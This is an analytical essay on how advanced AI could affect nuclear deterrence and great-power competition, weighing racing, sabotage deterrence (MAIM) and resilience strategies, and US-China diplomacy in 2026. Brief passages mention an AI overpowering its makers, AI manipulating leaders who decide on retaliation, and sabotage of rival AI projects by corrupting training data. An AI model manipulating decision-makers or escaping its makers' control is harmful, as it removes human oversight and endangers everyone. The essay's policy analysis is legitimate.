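*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leader and a follower in thousands of simulations. In some, the early lead fades as technology spreads, but in others a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. This can happen without AI improving itself, because the leader learns from using its AI widely and spends the profits on more hardware. The follower has the best chance of preventing this while the gap is still small. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that people can reliably control it, so it shows that lasting dominance is possible but not how likely it is.

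Growth closer to ordinary rates would take much longer to matter. Another RAND model suggests that adopting AI agents could raise an economy's annual growth rate by 3.8 percentage points. If a country kept that advantage for 20 years, its economy would roughly double relative to that of a rival growing at the old rate. The country that pulls ahead might not be a democracy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that authoritarian countries could grow faster by saving more or ignoring environmental rules.

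Forethought deliberately sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, an important omission if some of them have nuclear weapons. Fearon replies that wealth no longer enables conquest, because even a vastly richer country cannot safely invade a state that can destroy its cities.

This argument is convincing about invasion, but wealth could still help to defeat retaliation later. If the leader's economy were 50 times as big as its rival's and both spent the same share on the contest, the leader could spend up to $50 on missile defence for each dollar its rival spent on missiles. That would overcome many of the cost disadvantages that now make missile defence impractical against a large arsenal. A country that outgrew its rival could therefore slowly acquire a decisive weapon.

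### A series of small demands

A much stronger state could instead take what it wanted a little at a time, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls salami-slicing. In the essay's example, the United States wants China to accept Taiwan's independence. It uses AI to build an enormous conventional military advantage, while its propaganda persuades the Chinese elite that a war over Taiwan would end in humiliation. It also carries out deniable attacks on Chinese industry and research. China has no good reason to start a nuclear war at any single point.

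The weakness in this plan, according to the essay, is that nobody knows in advance which demand will go too far. That may depend on whether a leader fears being overthrown, on domestic politics or on pride. A leader might put up with great losses and then react violently to a minor insult.

Small risks also add up. If each of 20 demands has an independent 3% chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance that at least one does is about 46%. Keeping the total below 5% would require a risk under 0.26% per demand, and no government can measure a risk that small.

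Earlier successes would not make the next demand safe. Suppose the stronger state knows only that one of its 20 demands will cross the line, and that each is equally likely to be the one. The first demand has a 5% chance of crossing it, but if the first 15 pass safely, the 16th has a 20% chance. Later demands would probably also concern things the rival values more. When nuclear powers compete in taking risks, how much each side cares matters at least as much as strength.

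The stronger state might also become more willing to take risks. Replying to a reader of the essay, the author suggests that leaders whose economies run on machines would have less practical need to protect their citizens and might find brinkmanship more attractive. That would weaken the usual assumption that the state defending its vital interests cares more about the outcome.

AI might also be able to manipulate the people who decide whether to retaliate. The essay tentatively predicts that this would work on an ordinary person, but not on a leader with trustworthy AI advisers. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade leaders to act against their core interests. He thinks suspicion of AI propaganda would make nationalists resist harder.

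### Whether nuclear weapons only buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons give a country only time, which helps only if the country can improve its own AI and weapons in the meantime. Such a country can use each delay to make its arsenal harder to destroy, which creates another delay. The essay predicts that a country without AI will eventually lose.

The essay therefore predicts that China will keep its deterrent, but that Russia and the smaller nuclear powers will not. China could use its own AI to automate its factories, protect its leaders from manipulation and invent new weapons. If self-copying factories spread across the United States and China, Russia would lose the influence it gets from oil and trade, leaving it with nuclear threats that are of little use in most disputes. Most of the smaller nuclear powers depend on other countries more than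 Russia does, and according to the essay, they could become vassals without anyone attacking them.

The verdict on China is the most convincing of these, and the verdict on the smaller powers is the least convincing. These powers include India, which has one of the world's largest economies, and Britain and France, which are American allies. North Korea depends on China for most of its trade, yet it carried out six nuclear tests that China opposed. The verdict on Russia is plausible as a claim about its influence abroad. But the prediction that such countries will eventually be destroyed goes much further. Their old warheads would still work after their economies fell behind, so the prediction assumes that somebody will find a way to defeat their retaliation.

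### The Soviet collapse as a precedent

The essay's main historical example is the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991 while it had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads. In the 1980s it spent perhaps 15% of its national output on its armed forces, while the United States spent about 6% of an economy at least twice as large. The essay argues that the cost of the arms race contributed to the collapse, and most historians would accept that it played some part.

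But it was far from the only cause. The Soviet Union had carried a heavy military burden for decades, and the CIA's estimates show no sharp rise in its military spending in response to the American build-up of the early 1980s. The price of oil, which the country relied on for foreign currency, roughly halved in 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms loosened the Communist Party's control and allowed nationalist movements to grow. By comparison, North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s, even though the country has been much poorer relative to its rivals than the Soviet Union ever was.

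The United States did not impose the Soviet collapse either. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", and his government worried about who would control the warheads if the Soviet Union broke up. After the collapse, Russia kept its nuclear arsenal, and it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

A better example of what wealth can obtain from a nuclear power came a year earlier. In 1990 Gorbachev agreed that a united Germany could stay in NATO, and West Germany provided about 15 billion marks in payments and credit as Soviet troops prepared to leave. The Soviet Union gave up its most important position in Europe without a war, partly because it needed the money. But Gorbachev was unwilling to hold Eastern Europe by force, and a different leader might have refused the deal.

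### What a dominant state could still obtain

A state with subnuclear dominance could probably exclude a nuclear rival from many markets, win over the rival's allies with money and protection, and take marginal territory that the rival would not risk a nuclear war to keep. It might control most activity in space. It could also buy concessions, as West Germany did. All this could leave the rival with little influence outside its own borders, without nuclear retaliation ever being an obviously sensible response.

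The dominant state could not safely invade its rival, overthrow its government or force it to disarm, because a nuclear power is most likely to use nuclear weapons to resist these actions. Taiwan is a less clear case because China does not govern it but treats it as a vital interest. Even a state with overwhelming conventional superiority could not be sure whether China would accept the loss of Taiwan or fight a nuclear war to prevent it.

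## How belief in a decisive weapon affects policy

A government may react to the prospect of a decisive weapon long before anyone has built one, even if the weapon would never work. If its leaders expect to lose their nuclear deterrent, they may add to their arsenal, leave themselves less time to decide whether to fire, or attack a rival's weapons project while they still can.

### Reality and perception

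In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on when AGI arrives or what it can do than on what leaders expect. So even if Fearon is right that AI will not make a disarming first strike possible, a frightened government might still start a war to prevent one.

Fear of a future weapon has already led countries to build more weapons of their own. Russia, for example, apparently developed its Poseidon torpedo partly in response to American missile defences, although the existing defences could stop only a small fraction of Russia's warheads.

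Shortening the time for a decision is more dangerous, because it can mean acting before a second kind of sensor confirms a warning. Suppose satellites and radars each give one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes, and do so independently. A government that waits for both to agree would face a false alarm about once in 26,000 years, compared with once a year if it acted on its satellites alone. The real difference is smaller, because officers can often recognise a false alarm and two kinds of sensor may share a fault, but dropping the second check still greatly reduces safety.

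The third reaction is a preventive attack. Mueller lists the possible targets of an attack on an AI project: data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models and the people who build them. The methods range from missiles to cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination.

Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 5% chance of producing a decisive weapon, and rates that outcome as a loss of 100. An attack with a 50% chance of stopping the project would then reduce its expected loss by 2.5. If it thinks the chance is 40%, the reduction is 20. If the attack is an airstrike with a 10% chance of starting a war, also rated as a loss of 100, it adds an expected loss of 10, so the government would order it only at the higher estimate. A secret cyberattack with a 1% chance of starting the same war adds an expected loss of 1, so the government might order it at either estimate. Because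 the calculation uses the government's estimate, the result is the same whether or not the weapon would really work.

Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, and small or deniable attacks to be harder to prevent. He also thinks leaders rarely take large risks knowingly when they go to war. The historical record partly supports him. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, as it had against preventive war with the Soviet Union.

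Desperate governments are less predictable. Japan attacked the much stronger United States in 1941 because its leaders thought their position would only get worse, and Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI might feel the same. They might instead be content to come second, steal the American research and put it to better use. Or they might doubt that the US government could control an AI that a private company had built.

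Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when neither side knows how close the other is. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues that the danger is speed, which makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, which is unlikely if both governments think the winner will gain military dominance.

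Mueller advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. The US government would find this difficult even if it tried, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims and get more attention on the subject than the government does.

### If deterrence survives, and if it fails

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) presents a dilemma for anyone who believes that the winner of the AI race will rule the world. If AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner still cannot safely attack a nuclear power, so it will not rule the world. If AI breaks deterrence, the race endangers everyone, whoever wins.

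According to the article, if the United States lost the AI race but nuclear deterrence survived, it could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its ability to use force abroad, because a threat to start a nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea would not be believable. Proxy wars might become more common, since the leader in AI could expect to win them.

If a country thought AI was about to defeat its deterrent, it might take extreme precautions. The United States could let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not delay retaliation. Other countries might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone sends a coded cancellation at regular intervals. If such a system required a daily cancellation, and each one had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of an accidental launch within ten years would be about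 3.6%.

Goldstein and Salib also imagine a weak state threatening to cause a nuclear winter by exploding a nuclear stockpile hidden in a remote place, which would make missile defence irrelevant. This threat is weaker than it sounds because forecasts of nuclear winter rely mainly on smoke from burning cities, and bombs exploded in a desert or on an ice sheet would produce far less smoke.

The dilemma is a good argument against expecting the winner to rule in safety, but it omits intermediate outcomes. AI might defeat Russia's deterrent but not China's, or give its owner dominance in conflicts below the nuclear level, which would be very valuable. A government that accepts that the race endangers everyone could also still prefer to be the one that ends up with the weapon.

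### The argument of "The Manhattan Trap"

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and have good reason to stop it. Neither country would need to start an all-out nuclear war to do so. A cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres might look less dangerous to them than letting the project finish.

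The paper finds only three ways to race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war. The rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but that is hard when a project needs huge amounts of electricity and many thousands of chips. Or the rivals might think they could win, which means the race is close and nobody has time for safety. Without good security, China could steal the research and eliminate the American lead, but good security would give China more reason to attack.

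In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the players who fell behind in AI regularly went to war with the leader. This is weak evidence of how states would act, because people attack more readily in a game, where nobody can die.

An AI that could overpower every rival's armed forces could also overpower its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country, which might make a coup much easier.

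Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do so too. That conclusion depends heavily on how much a country would gain by racing alone:

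| Value of being the only one to race | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 9.9 | More than 91% |
| 12 | Restraint never pays |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In an early 2026 study, RAND found that the AGI race could take this form. So the disagreement is about how good it would be to win alone, which depends on how likely the winner is to be attacked or to lose control of its AI.

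### Whether losing would be worse

The usual reply is that the race is dangerous but losing it would be worse. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this is correct. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would go ahead.

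The example leaves out the risk of war. If racing also carried an independent 11% chance of an equally disastrous war, its total risk would reach 20% and it would lose its advantage. Stopping would be the better choice if an agreement reduced the chance that China goes ahead to less than 10%.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

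The harm from losing depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, the loser gives up influence and perhaps some allies, which hardly justifies a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it does not, the loser could have to accept whatever terms the winner sets, and the case for taking that risk is much stronger. But the rival then also has the most to fear from losing, and so the most reason to attack. A country that mainly fears losing its deterrent can instead protect its submarines, missiles and communications at lower cost.

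### Racing for a lead

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Such a policy assumes that the United States can get far enough ahead, stay in control of its AI and use the lead before China catches up or attacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites could easily find the project's enormous data centre, and that many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. They think the project would most likely cause a severe escalation, even if it never produced a superweapon.

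These objections apply to an open bid for a strategic monopoly. A country can want better AI than its rivals for other reasons, including economic growth, stronger conventional forces and better protection for its own nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But a rival may not be able to tell whether the United States is seeking a general lead or superintelligence.

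### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the great powers deter each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government that wanted to gain a monopoly through AI would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it was finished, so it would not try. They think this is already the default, because data centres are easy to spy on and hard to protect. Putting one underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one.

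A rival would escalate its response in steps, beginning by spying on the project. The rival could then sabotage it secretly, for instance by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that was not enough, it could openly attack data centres or power plants with cyberweapons, then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement would need upkeep. They want governments to agree on the steps of escalation in advance, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections and avoid fortifying their projects. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

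The comparison with nuclear deterrence is useful but not very close:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | Progress on an AI project |
| What the other side can see | Missile launches, within minutes | Buildings and power use, but not what the AI can do |
| Damage | Destroyed cities | Lost time, equipment and software |
| Recovery | Decades, if ever | Probably months or years |
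| When a state must act | After an attack, if its forces are secure | Before the project succeeds |

Dangerous AI development is hard to detect because the same data centre can serve ordinary customers one day and train a dangerous model the next. Software may also improve without any new construction. Inspections would help, but they would require governments to reveal some of their most valuable secrets.

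AI progress has no threshold as clear as a nuclear explosion. One candidate is AI that helps to design its successors, but according to Common Dreams (2026), Amodei wrote in September that AI had increasingly been doing this at Anthropic since about the summer, and China did not attack. A stricter threshold, such as AI research with no people involved, would be hard to verify from outside. Mueller adds that a precise red line encourages a rival to go right up to it, while a vague one is less believable.

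A threat of damage may not deter a country that can recover from it. If the United States were seven months ahead of China in AI and an attack set it back by six, it would still be a month ahead, and China would have to attack again. After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger, secret weapons programme. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter the attacker either. Mueller points out that a country losing the AI race might gladly lose its own weaker project if it could destroy its rival's stronger one.

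Another weakness of secret sabotage is that it is hard to distinguish from an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training an AI model often goes wrong by itself, which makes sabotage easy to hide. But a government that blames its own engineers for a sabotaged run has not learned to fear its rival. It might also blame its rival for an ordinary bug.

Mueller also doubts that wrecking the American AI industry would be easy, because it is large and spread across several companies. If he is right, a small attack would achieve little, and an attack big enough to matter might start a war. Sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence most in timing, because a country with a secure second strike can wait, while one relying on sabotage has to act before it is too late. In that respect the policy is closer to the preventive wars that some Americans proposed in the 1940s than to the deterrence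 that followed.

### Preparing to ride it out

RAND's alternative is to ensure that a rival's breakthrough would not be a disaster. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI industry more resilient to attack and developing counters to an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. Their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr similarly favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war.

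The strategy assumes that a country can survive being second. That is plausible if the leader's advantage grows over years, because the country can keep adapting, but less plausible if the leader gains an overwhelming advantage within weeks.

Mueller's chapter in the earlier collection shows why resilience is hard to achieve. A country has to spend money and accept slower progress before any attack happens, and private companies may refuse to do so. Leaving a few weak points unprotected may waste the rest of the effort, because the attacker can choose where to strike. Resilience also conflicts with the sabotage policy, which depends on each side's data centres staying vulnerable. If the United States protected its data centres, China might conclude that it was preparing to seize a monopoly. Resilience would also do little about an AI that its makers could not control.

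Of the three policies, the case for resilience depends least on knowing whether a decisive weapon is possible. Better-protected forces would make such a weapon harder to use, and if none is possible, the country has wasted some money without provoking anyone much. Racing and sabotage could both cause a war even if the weapon is impossible.

### The American and Chinese governments in late 2026

President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning. When a reporter asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, Trump answered that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He did not say what the winner would gain, so the remark does not show that he expects a decisive weapon, though a nervous Chinese official could read it that way.

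China's foreign ministry replied the next day by warning against "malicious competition" and fear-mongering, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* reported. Xi Jinping, visiting Washington later that month, said that people must always keep AI under control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. China gives up little by making such statements while it is behind, and it is still competing hard.

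The two governments did agree at that summit to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would count. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese version in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) says "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A working channel could help a government explain that a strange failure in its rival's warning system was not the start of an attack, provided the rival believed it.

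On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). The declaration does not mention AI, missile defence or limits on any weapon.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep people involved in any major military action that uses AI. He added that competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips four days earlier. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement, so its scope is unclear. If it covers missile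 defence in orbit, allowing a person time to decide could more than double the number of interceptors needed.

The main American proposals to slow AI development have come from the industry. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down together and called for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but David Sacks, who has shaped much of Trump's AI policy, said the idea smacked of "regulatory capture", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

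In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. If the American lead is about seven months, as Pimpale estimates, and China did not wait as well, three or four such delays could erase it, so the plan would be much easier to sustain if China adopted something similar. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
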